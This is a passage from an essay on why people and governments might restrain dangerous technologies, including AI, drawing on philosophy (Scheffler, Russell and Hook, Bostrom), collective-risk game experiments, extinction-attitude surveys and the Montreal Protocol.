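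If "humanity" means the people now alive, the argument from its interest in survival is the one that Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, made using the value of a statistical life. It supports as much restraint as their calculations do, and it is open to Bostrom's reply that the living might do better to take the risk. If "humanity" means everyone who might ever live, the argument depends almost entirely on people who don't exist yet, so it needs a moral premise about duties to them, even if the conclusion is called prudence.

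### Groups that outlive their members

The best reply is that people already accept that other groups have long-run interests. In 2015 Britain finished repaying money it had borrowed in 1835 to compensate slave owners when it abolished slavery. Everyone who arranged the loan was long dead, but the debt was still Britain's. A finance minister can also say that a loan will harm the country in 60 years without having any particular citizen in mind. If a state can have debts and interests over such periods, perhaps humanity can too.

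Philosophers have theories of how a group can be an agent without a mind of its own. Sandberg cites Christian List and Philip Pettit, who explain a group's agency by the way its members organise their decisions, and David Copp, who argues that a group can be morally responsible for something even if none of its members is. These theories make it reasonable to say that a state decides, promises and breaks its promises.

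But something can be an agent without its welfare mattering for its own sake. Czechoslovakia ceased to exist at the end of 1992, when it peacefully divided into two countries. If its former citizens lived just as well afterwards, it is hard to say what was bad about that. A state's long-run interests seem to be those of its successive generations of citizens, whom its institutions allow it to serve. Likewise, humanity's interests would be those of successive generations, and the question of what the living owe to other generations would remain.

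Humanity also lacks most of the institutions that make a state an agent. Sandberg adopts the philosopher Miranda Fricker's account, in which a group has a virtue if its members commit themselves, as members, to a good end because it is good, and reliably achieve it. If investors lost interest in a dangerous technology because it was unprofitable, the danger would fall, but this wouldn't count as collective prudence because the investors weren't trying to protect humanity. Sandberg thinks that treaties sometimes let humanity act together, but that rivalry between states leaves it with too little control over its own behaviour to be fully autonomous. He thinks this might change as global institutions develop.

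If humanity came to have an interest of its own, it would have a prudential reason to hold back from dangerous technologies. But an American or Chinese minister acts for one country. A minister who sacrificed that country's advantage for humanity would still be acting for the sake of others, unless the country's citizens already had a stake in what happened to humanity after their deaths.

### Why the living need successors

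The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that people do have a stake in humanity's survival. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives, but that a disaster will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He then asks whether scientists would keep looking for a cure for cancer, and whether couples would still want children.

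The disaster would kill people the reader loves, so grief could explain much of the dismay. Scheffler therefore adds a second case, like the one in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but no more people will be born. Scheffler expects apathy and despair in this case too.

If people knew that humanity would soon die out, medical research, political reform, new buildings and environmental protection would seem to lose some of their point. According to Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, Scheffler thinks the same might be true of art, history and theoretical physics, and possibly even food, drink and sex. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare separates several possible effects. People might see weaker reasons for a project, care less about it or stop believing it worthwhile. It also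 gives Scheffler's explanation for the dismay people would feel, which is that to value something is partly to want it to last.

Everyone now alive will be dead in about 120 years, and most people carry on cheerfully despite knowing this. The infertility case involves no extra deaths. It only prevents strangers from being born, yet it seems much worse. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the existence of those strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

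This kind of concern differs from both narrow self-interest and impartial duty. Suppose a woman is restoring a forest that will take 200 years to mature. She will get nothing from the people who walk in it, so her reason for wanting them to exist isn't selfish in the ordinary sense. But she has a personal stake in their existence, because her own work would lose its point without them. Unlike a duty to future people, this reason would disappear if she stopped caring about the forest.

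Scheffler's argument gives a government that considers only its living citizens another reason to prevent extinction, besides the years of life they would lose. It also adds a harm that Bostrom's timing model leaves out, because a launch that killed everyone would ruin the projects of people already near death. This harm would be smaller if the launch could succeed as Bostrom hopes, since someone who expects to live another 1,400 years can see a forest mature.

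The argument requires less than longtermism does. The woman needs a few centuries of successors, and a cancer researcher may need only one or two generations. Neither needs humanity to last for a billion years or to number 10^17. Extinction in the year 5000 would do little damage to most people's projects, so the risk of it would give them little reason of this kind to hold back.

One objection is that Scheffler's prediction of how people would react doesn't settle how they ought to react. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman (2018) argues that people without successors could find enough other worthwhile projects to make up for the ones they lost. A researcher who gave up on a cure that would take too long to find might look after patients, learn the piano or spend more time with friends. Her life as a whole need not be worse, though it could still be right to lament that no one would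 follow. If Timmerman is right, the living would lose less from extinction than Scheffler supposes. But the argument works best for people with years of warning, because a sudden catastrophe would give them no time to find other projects.

The philosopher Mark Johnston raised a different objection when he reviewed the book for Boston Review. He compared each generation's dependence on the next to a Ponzi scheme, in which early investors get their returns from later ones. If people's lives have value only because of the next generation, and there will someday be a last generation, then the lives of the last generation have no value, and so neither do anyone else's.

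How much eventual extinction would reduce the value of earlier generations' projects depends on how much those projects need successors. Suppose a generation's projects are worth 100 if anyone follows and 60 if no one does. The last generation's projects are worth 60, but the previous generation's are still worth 100 because it had successors. Extinction would make every generation's projects worthless only if each generation's projects had no value unless the next generation's did, and most projects aren't like that. A bridge that carries people for a century was worth building even if nobody uses it afterwards.

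Some people, such as those who live for good meals and the company of friends their own age, have little at stake in Scheffler's cases, and argument cannot give them more. Scheffler's claim is also a conjecture about billions of people, based largely on readers' reactions to imaginary cases. It shows how living people could have a strong interest in humanity's survival, but does not establish how many of them do.

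### Survival or freedom

An interest in survival can compete with other interests. During the Cold War, many people believed they might have to choose between survival and freedom. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers discussed this choice in a 1956 radio speech and a 1958 book about the atom bomb. Andrén (2019), in *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility*, reports that Jaspers thought nuclear weapons were likely to end human life unless people changed. Jaspers wanted treaties that limited what states could do, but he did not trust treaties alone. He believed political leaders would act responsibly only in a society of responsible individuals.

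Jaspers considered total rule, his term for a totalitarian government that leaves nobody any freedom, as grave a danger as the bomb, because it could take away whatever made life worth living. He left open the possibility that a free people might be right to risk nuclear destruction to escape total rule, but he gave no criterion for deciding. The same concern appears in his 1949 book on the course of history. *In the Shadow of Modern Colonialism* (Schelkshorn, 2026) recounts that he foresaw there a struggle between a world empire and a world order based on rights. Either could end war between states, so the wish to survive gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

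The British philosopher Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook argued about this choice in *The New Leader*, an American magazine, in 1958. Russell had helped found the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, and Hook was a former Marxist who had become a fierce opponent of communism. Russell says in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* that Hook thought the end of the human race would be better than Russian rule of the world.

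Russell replied that a tyranny, unlike extinction, can end. Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, points out that people eventually reformed or swept away all of history's many dreadful tyrannies. In the exchange with Hook, he said that the Mongol ruler Genghis Khan was horrible but that Kublai Khan, only a generation later, was admirable. If a world tyranny had a one-in-five chance of ending in any century, there would be an 89% chance of it ending within a thousand years.

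Russell later admitted that Hook could have found plenty of examples on the other side and that his own case was "not a logical argument". The weak point of his case is the assumption that tyrannies end. Past tyrants died, lost wars or faced rebellions they hadn't seen coming. A world government with no foreign enemies and the means to watch everyone might face none of these dangers for a very long time, and people who surrendered to it would then have little to hope for.

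Hook (1962) denied that the choice was between war and surrender. He expected the balance of terror to last until both sides could disarm under inspection, and he called it dogmatism to predict that a nuclear war would destroy all life. Russell thought the balance itself too dangerous. American radar had mistaken flights of birds, and at least once the moon, for Soviet missiles. He wrote that an accidental war was improbable in any one month but became almost certain over the years. If the chance were half a per cent a month, it would reach 70% over 20 years. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war or a surrender, as Hook had hoped, but one good outcome cannot show how large the risk was.

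Hook's deeper objection was to the idea that survival comes before every other consideration. In *The Cold War and the West*, he imagines a sinking ship from which nobody will escape. It would still be wrong for the passengers to trample one another on the way to the lifeboats, so right and wrong don't depend on anyone's surviving. He also accused his opponents of inconsistency for saying both that life under any conditions was better than death and that the survivors of a nuclear war would envy the dead. And he asked what difference it makes whether a war is just or unjust if the aim is survival on any terms.

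Hook recalled that when only the United States had atomic weapons, Russell had urged it to threaten the Soviet Union with them. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter*, Russell explained that he had always aimed to prevent a war in which both sides could cause "world-wide disaster", and that new circumstances called for new methods. His explanation is consistent, and it means that the same concern for survival supported nuclear threats in the 1940s and disarmament in the 1950s.

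Russell also made a moral argument that limits what the defenders of freedom may do. A nuclear war would kill people in India and Africa who wanted no part in the quarrel, and he thought no country had a right to kill them to preserve its own form of government. Worldview's *To the Summit—Reluctantly* reports a similar point from Hannah Arendt, that a man may choose between liberty and death for himself but not for the whole human race.

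*The Quick and the Dead*, a 1958 editorial in *Worldview*, an American journal of ethics and foreign affairs, went further. The writer Irving Kristol had asked whether no world at all might ever be preferable to some worlds, and the editorial answered that it never could be. This is too strong, since a world in which everyone suffered without relief or hope might well be worse than an empty one. Arendt's point is easier to defend because it concerns who may decide and doesn't require survival to outweigh everything else.

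### A vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) raises the same problem without a foreign enemy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs happen to need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one in a kitchen from glass, metal and a battery.

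Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably stop states from harming one another, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause destruction even if it badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, so it need not involve extinction.

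If the danger comes from individuals, policing would have to be almost perfect. Take the earlier example of a million people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a plague in any year. If the police stopped 99% of attempts, the risk would fall from 63% to 1% a year, which still adds up to about 63% over a century. To keep the risk over the century to 1%, they would have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts.

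Bostrom therefore describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", his ironic name for a device with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts officers if it detects something suspicious. He doesn't recommend building the system now, and warns that it could help a despot crush all opposition. But he argues that if the world is vulnerable in this way, people have a reason to develop the capacity for such surveillance, though they must weigh that reason against the dangers.

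An argument from survival alone counts other dangers only if they affect the chance of survival. Suppose that inspecting laboratories would leave a 3% risk of extinction over the next century, and a permanent police state would leave a 2.9% risk. If only survival matters, the police state is better. Most living people would refuse it in their own interest, because they want more from life than to stay alive. Self-interest in this fuller sense therefore sets some limits on what people will do to survive.

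Humanity's interest in survival doesn't protect people the majority can sacrifice. Suppose that imprisoning 10,000 innocent biologists for life would lower the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point. That would save 80,000 living people on average, so nearly everyone outside prison would gain. Counting future people as well would favour imprisonment far more strongly. Moral arguments based only on total benefits therefore limit such sacrifices no better than arguments from survival do, and may permit more of them.

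Moral arguments about what each person may claim from others limit how far collective restraint may go. Some limits are absolute, such as Riedener's ban on killing and lying. Less strict views can allow some coercion of innocent people. For example, a government may quarantine someone with a deadly infection, but only while the person is infectious and no milder measure would work, and it owes that person food and care. By the same reasoning, it could inspect biologists' laboratories and restrict access to dangerous samples, but it would have to show that these measures were inadequate before making anyone wear a camera around their neck.

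Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Sandberg writes that such an agency might be very good at reducing risk and still be profoundly unvirtuous. Humanity would then act as one agent without being the kind of agent Ord hopes for.

### A surviving future and a good one

So far, the comparison has been between survival and freedom in the near future. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, make a broader comparison in their 2025 essay series *Better Futures*. They divide the expected value of the future into two factors, the probability that humanity survives and the value of the future if it does. They argue that increasing that value may matter at least as much as making survival more likely.

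Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving future would be 10% as good as the best one it could realistically achieve. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%. Making a surviving future as good as possible, with the same chance of survival, would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

The result depends on the low figure of 10%. If a surviving future would be 80% as good as the best, the two possible gains are equal. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse defend low figures by arguing that one serious moral mistake could eliminate most of the future's value. People in the past kept slaves without thinking it wrong, and a rich and peaceful civilisation might make a comparable mistake, for example by mistreating enormous numbers of conscious digital minds. Critics can reply that nobody knows how good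 the best future would be and people who disagree about ethics will give different figures. The larger possible gain may also be harder to achieve, since there is more agreement about how to prevent a pandemic than about what would make the year 3000 go well.

A halt that requires coercion could raise the chance of survival and still lower the expected value of the future. Suppose a world dictatorship would enforce a ban on dangerous AI and raise the chance of survival from 80% to 90%, but would cut the value of the future if humanity survives from 50% of the best possible to 20%. The expected value would fall from 40% to 18%. A voluntary halt with the same effect on survival would raise it to 45%, and more if people used the time to decide wisely what to build.

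This is a moral argument, since hardly anyone now alive has a personal stake in how good the year 3000 is. It also bears on Russell's reply to Hook that people should survive first and improve the world afterwards. That makes sense as long as later generations can undo what earlier ones did, but MacAskill argues that some choices made this century may be very hard to reverse, particularly if those in power use AI to enforce their institutions indefinitely.

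## What experiments show about self-interest and concern for others

Researchers have used surveys and games played for real money to find out which reasons for restraint motivate people. In the games, players give up some of their money to prevent a shared loss. The experimenters vary how likely the loss is, how much the players know about it and who gains if they prevent it.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

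Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the best-known of these games in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma* (2008). Students played in groups of six, each starting with €40 and paying €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. If a group collected €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If the group fell short, they lost all of that money with a probability of 90% in ten groups, 50% in another ten and 10% in the last ten. The two right-hand columns below show what a player could expect to take home.

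| Risk of loss | Groups that reached the target | If everyone pays €20 | If nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | none | €20 | €36 |

These results roughly match what self-interested players would do. At a 10% risk, players did better on average by paying nothing. At 90%, everyone stood to gain from success, but half the groups still failed, mostly by a small amount. The players couldn't talk to one another, and each could hope that someone else would make up the difference.

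Reaching the target cost half of each person's money, which was too much to pay to remove a 10% risk, so the experiment doesn't show that people ignore risks that small. If the target had cost only €2 each, paying would have been worthwhile even at 10%, since it would have prevented an average loss of €4 each.

### Why a known danger point helps

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to collect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know this. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents and ten more at €1, and every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

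Suppose the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine members each buy 15. The tenth member's 15 chips then determine whether the group reaches 150. They cost €6 and pay back 75 cents, but they also save their buyer €15, so a selfish player buys them. If nobody else buys any, one player can't reach 150 alone and does best to buy none. A game with these incentives is called an assurance game. Eight of the ten groups succeeded. In each of the two that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised.

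If the number of chips needed could instead be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, or 20 cents with the usual 5-cent payment, and €2 to the group of ten. Since an extra chip costs €1 once the cheap ones are gone, the group gains if members buy more, but each member loses by buying. Fear of disaster no longer deters free-riding, and the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma. In the experiment, groups pledged 158 chips on average and bought 77. Every group suffered the disaster, and only one had bought enough chips to lower its probability, to 93%.

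Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not have the same harmful effect. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20 but the number of chips needed was still 150, all ten groups succeeded.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the level of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. If the number of chips needed to prevent disaster lies between 145 and 155, each chip in that range lowers the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to its buyer, more than the chip costs. If the number lies between 140 and 160, each chip in that range is worth only 75 cents, less than it costs. Selfish players should therefore cooperate only when the range is narrower. With the narrower range, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance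 of avoiding disaster. With the wider range, all ten groups suffered the disaster. Behaviour changed close to where self-interest predicted, which is good evidence that self-interest sustained cooperation in the successful groups.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people can no longer control it, and expert opinion varies widely. If this game is a good guide, fear of catastrophe won't be enough to maintain a halt, and the parties will also need penalties. But the game is more like climate change than an AI race. The danger in the game depended on everyone's combined actions, whereas a single superintelligence project might be dangerous enough by itself to deter a party from cheating.

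*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face a danger threshold, even an uncertain one, than when they face none. Small disasters along the way may help less than people expect. In the experiment reported in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, groups that suffered losses before the end of the game reached the final target no more often than groups that had been spared. This is weak evidence against the common hope that a minor AI accident would frighten governments into cooperating.

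### When later generations get the benefit

In all these games, the people who paid were also the people they protected. *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet, 2013) describes a version that Jacquet ran with Milinski and others to separate those who paid from those who benefited. Again, six players had €40 each and a group target of €120, but they now kept their unspent money whatever happened. If the group reached the target, it earned a bonus of €45 per player. If it didn't, it had a 90% chance of losing that bonus. Some groups would receive the bonus the next day and others after seven weeks. For the rest, the experimenters would spend it on planting oak trees, which would mainly benefit later generations. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) gives the results.

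| Use of the bonus | Groups that reached the target | Average collected |
|---|---|---|
| Cash the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| Cash after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| Oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

A purely selfish player would have paid nothing towards the trees, so the €57 suggests some concern for others. But the total was too low, and raising half the target achieves almost nothing in a game with a threshold. One group came within €4 of the target. Jacquet thinks groups might have done better if players had not been anonymous or could have rewarded and punished one another. The comparison also changes both who benefits and what they receive, because later generations would get trees instead of money. A player who cared about them but doubted the value of the oaks would have looked selfish.

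Moral appeals can recover much of the lost cooperation. Hurlstone, Price and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in Australia with 180 people, mostly students, in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*. Nine of ten groups reached the target when playing for cash, and two of ten did when playing for trees. Another ten groups played for trees but read three short messages during the game, and seven of them reached the target. The messages reminded players that they would die and that their actions would outlive them, described how helpless future people are, and recalled what soldiers had sacrificed in the Second World War.

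With so few groups, a difference as large as seven against two would arise about 7% of the time even if the messages did nothing. The messages also told players outright that they had a responsibility to act on climate change, so some may have paid to please the experimenters. More players gave nothing as the rounds went on, which suggests the effect might fade.

The appeal to past sacrifices, which resembles Ord's argument from the past, seemed to work best. Groups gave 52% more after this appeal than groups without messages did, compared with 32% more after the message about the helplessness of future people and 24% more after the one about mortality. (These figures correct the paper's baseline, which covers three rounds of play even though one message in each game covered four.) Not all of the extra giving came from concern for others, because the message about mortality appealed partly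 to the wish to be remembered well.

A personal stake also helps. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), players given a 50% chance of being the next generation themselves generally left more behind than the others.

### Generous majorities and binding votes

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, studied people whose choices could leave later players with nothing. Five players, called a generation, share a pool of 100 units and may each take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for five new players. If they take more, no later generation gets anything. After each generation there is an 80% chance of another. Since nobody plays twice, a selfish player always takes 20.

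Most players weren't selfish, and 68% of all players took ten units or fewer. But only four of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation had refilled, and no full pool reached the fourth generation. This is mostly because, if 68% of people show restraint, only 15% of groups of five will consist entirely of such people. Even if moral enhancement raised the share of people who show restraint to 90%, only 59% of groups would.

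In another 20 games, the players voted. Each proposed an amount, and everyone received the middle proposal. Three restrained players could now overrule two greedy ones, and all 20 pools survived until their games ended. If 68% of voters are restrained, they will have a majority in 81% of groups. With voting, the share of restrained players rose to 88%, which gives them a majority in 99% of groups. Hauser and colleagues think voting reassured people who were willing to make a sacrifice but feared that others would make it pointless.

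The vote worked only when it bound everyone. In another 20 games, three players voted and the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate thousands of longer games. In those simulations, 84% of pools survived 15 generations when the vote bound all five players, and 1.5% did when it bound only three.

A society can need enforceable rules even if most of its members are generous, because a few people can destroy what the rest preserve. But rules could not replace moral concern in this experiment, because a selfish majority would have voted to take everything and forced the generous minority to help deplete the pool. Voting also worked less well when groups had to take less to preserve the pool. Each time Hauser and colleagues lowered the amount a group could safely take by ten units, a pool's chance of surviving a generation fell by about 15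 percentage points.

Other rules help less. Lohse and Waichman (2020) let players punish members of their own generation, but this was only partly successful in promoting cooperation with future generations (*The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*).

Binding votes seem to sustain cooperation even under the kind of uncertainty that undermined it among Barrett and Dannenberg's players. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, told some players only that the safe total lay between 30 and 50 units. Voting still preserved the pools, and uncertainty made little difference with or without voting. One likely explanation is that these players had no selfish reason to hold back, since only their successors would suffer the disaster. Knowing the exact danger point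 gives selfish people a reason to cooperate only when they would suffer the disaster themselves.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Players in these games were protecting successors who would certainly exist if the game went on, but extinction would prevent successors from existing at all. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to make a version of Parfit's comparison. Participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the three in that order, from best to worst, then said which step was worse, from no deaths to 80% or from 80% to everyone. Those who chose the second step judged extinction uniquely bad, as Parfit did.

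The table gives the share who chose it. Different people answered each version of the question.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die, not people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile, and nobody is killed | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
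| Survivors' descendants enjoy a wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Without a prompt, most people appear to judge a catastrophe by its death toll, and one that kills 80% of people already causes most of the deaths possible. Mostly they overlook the value of the future rather than reject it, since reading one paragraph about it doubled the share who agreed with Parfit. The version with a wonderful future raised the share further, but it described a world without war, crime or sadness, which no campaigner could honestly promise. The survey also measured only people's judgements minutes after they read the text, not what they would give up.

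The sterility version is close to Scheffler's infertility case. If living people depend on having successors as much as he thinks, losing the last 20% of births should seem far worse than losing the first 80%. Fewer than half of the British respondents and under a third of the Americans thought so. But respondents may not foresee how they would feel if births stopped.

People can also think extinction is terrible without making its prevention their top priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". When another sample ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at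 5% and said it would have to be 30% for prevention to become the top priority. For the median Chinese respondent, the figures were 15% and 40%.

Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing Americans' priorities. In one study, they first asked some people how likely the death of a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This made extinction look larger by comparison, and the median probability of extinction that people required before putting its prevention first fell from 20% to 9.5%. But their priorities barely moved, from 0.54 to 0.64 on a scale from −3 to 3. In another study, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply a disaster's probability by its size. Their priorities didn't change, but their median estimate of the risk fell from 12% to 5%.

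That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to win support by citing Jones's or Bostrom's calculations. It also suggests that the probabilities people give in surveys are not firm beliefs. However, the fieldwork was done from 2022 to 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI, and the questions covered extinction from any cause.

### Whether Americans reject nuclear weapons on principle

Some political scientists believe that a moral taboo has kept states from using nuclear weapons since 1945. A taboo shouldn't weaken easily when breaking it becomes more useful, as Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested whether American opinion fits this description. They described a possible strike on a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory and varied how likely nuclear and conventional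 weapons were to destroy it. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally effective, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

Those who still objected mainly feared setting a precedent that might lead other states to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies. This reason is prudential, and it fails the ring test because a secret strike would set no precedent.

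But people who favour the more effective strike aren't necessarily acting out of self-interest. They may want to save the people the terrorists would kill, which is a moral aim. The experiment is evidence against an absolute prohibition, but it doesn't show that participants lacked moral concern.

Later survey experiments in the United States and India found similar attitudes. An article in Lawfare reports that 37 to 54% of respondents supported nuclear use, even by a foreign country. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents had little reason to fear retaliation. *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that theoretical flaws in this research make it a poor guide to why states haven't used the weapons. Public opinion is at most one influence on a president, and the respondents weren't responsible for the result.

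### Messages about AI

To learn which reasons persuade people to support AI regulation, researchers would need to show different arguments to randomly assigned groups and compare their support afterwards. One group might read about its own safety, and others about children, future generations, human dignity or national security. There is little evidence for any ranking of these arguments. Several recent surveys measure which attitudes go together with support for regulation, which is easier to study but doesn't show which arguments change that support.

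*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses 2023 survey responses from 1,099 Americans. Both people who saw more risk in AI and people who trusted the government were more likely to support slowing AI down or banning some advanced systems. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) finds that support for legal rules in the European Union depends heavily on whether people think the existing ones go far enough. Opinions are more closely tied to ideology and emotion among people who see AI mainly as a risk than among those who see it mainly as an opportunity.

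Neither result shows what effect a message would have. People who already distrust technology may both fear AI and want to regulate it, in which case frightening others would not necessarily change their political views. Coleman and colleagues' experiments, for example, changed people's beliefs about extinction without changing their priorities.

The wording of the questions can also hide the difference between self-interest and morality. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people whether AI is an opportunity or a risk "to human society", which includes both themselves and others. The Future of Life Institute's poll on superintelligence also doesn't separate the two motives.

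The nearest comparison comes from climate research, where Hurlstone's messages had a large effect. But those players decided about a few dollars in a laboratory, immediately after reading the appeals, and nobody argued the other side. Campaigners for AI regulation face opponents who warn about lost cures and Chinese dominance.

### From students to governments

The players were mostly students or online workers, and they had little at stake. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, a student could take home €32.50 if everyone in the group bought 15 chips, and €16 if nobody bought any. Balmford's players could earn a bonus of at most $1. Balmford and colleagues cite research in which larger stakes made little difference, but no experiment can create stakes comparable to national security.

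Findings that depend on incentives should carry over better than findings that depend on generosity. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted where cooperation would fail using only costs and probabilities. The same reasoning applies to any party, including a government, that wants to avoid a loss and can add up its costs. In Hauser's game, 68% of players left enough for the next generation. That result depended on those players and those sums, so it is no reason to expect the same share of governments to do so.

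Governments also differ from Jacquet's players in that they can meet repeatedly, inspect one another and punish cheats, which could help them cooperate. But they are unequal and disagree about the danger itself, which could make cooperation harder. The students could watch a wheel spin and see that the odds were as described, but two states negotiating over AI have no comparable way to check the risk. Each may suspect the other of exaggerating it or playing it down to gain an advantage.

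Someone deciding for a government is also spending other people's money and risking other people's lives. Balmford and colleagues mention an experiment in which groups cooperated less when elected representatives decided for them. Individual leaders may also matter a great deal. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments about a war with Iran and concludes that choices about nuclear weapons vary so much with context and personality that no single model of rational behaviour can predict them.

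Hauser and colleagues also looked for their result outside the laboratory and found that, among 128 countries, more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies. This held after they allowed for wealth, education and corruption, but a correlation between countries can't show that voting is the cause. The finding also concerns votes within countries, where a government can make the losers comply, whereas no world election could bind the United States and China. A treaty that some of the leading AI developers stayed out of would be more like the partial vote, in which two of the five players were free to take what they wanted.

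## The reasons behind earlier agreements on dangerous technologies

Governments and scientists have tried to hold back several dangerous technologies, with higher stakes than any laboratory game could reproduce. The table compares five cases. The last is mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet.

| Case | Reasons people gave | Main interests | What the parties agreed | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
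| Chemicals that destroy ozone | skin cancer, lasting damage to the atmosphere | health, a market for substitutes | a phase-out with trade sanctions | yes |
| Biological weapons | uncontrollable epidemics, peace | little military use to a nuclear power | a full ban without inspection | the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Nuclear weapons | human survival, the killing of civilians | deterrence, keeping the bomb from others | limits on who may have them, then a ban without the nuclear powers | the limits mostly held |
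| Heritable genome editing | safety, consent, equality | the reputation of other gene therapies | national laws and guidelines, no treaty | a scientist broke it in 2018 |
| Mirror bacteria | survival | the same, with few benefits to give up | a voluntary halt | so far |

The reasons people gave in public for an agreement may not be what caused it, and memoirs don't always reveal the cause. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, finds it remarkable that neither Richard Nixon nor his adviser Henry Kissinger mentions in his memoirs the decision to give up biological weapons. Private records from the time are better evidence, and so are cases in which a government's interests conflicted with its stated principles.

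### Ozone and the benefit of acting alone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were drifting up through the atmosphere and releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, so losing it would cause more skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every member of the United Nations has since joined, required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Later amendments required a complete phase-out.

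The legal scholar Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes this success largely to American self-interest. He compares the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions and which the United States never ratified. The table gives each protocol's costs and benefits to the United States, in billions of dollars. The Montreal figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency, and the Kyoto figures are based on work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

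| Treaty | Cost to the United States | Benefit if everyone complies | Benefit if only the United States acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | 21 | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Kyoto | 325 | 12 | about 0 |

In the two-threshold model, CFCs fell below the individual threshold for the United States. Continuing to use them would save $21 billion, but giving them up was worth 65 times as much to Americans even if no other country followed. The estimate could have been badly wrong without changing the decision. Because the United States stood to gain by acting alone, Sunstein denies that the ozone problem was a prisoner's dilemma. Many countries cut their emissions earlier and further than the treaty required.

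The United States would not have saved the ozone layer by acting alone. Sunstein reports projections that 50% of it would disappear by 2100 without controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the Montreal Protocol. So the United States had selfish reasons both to stop emitting ozone-depleting chemicals and to persuade other countries to stop.

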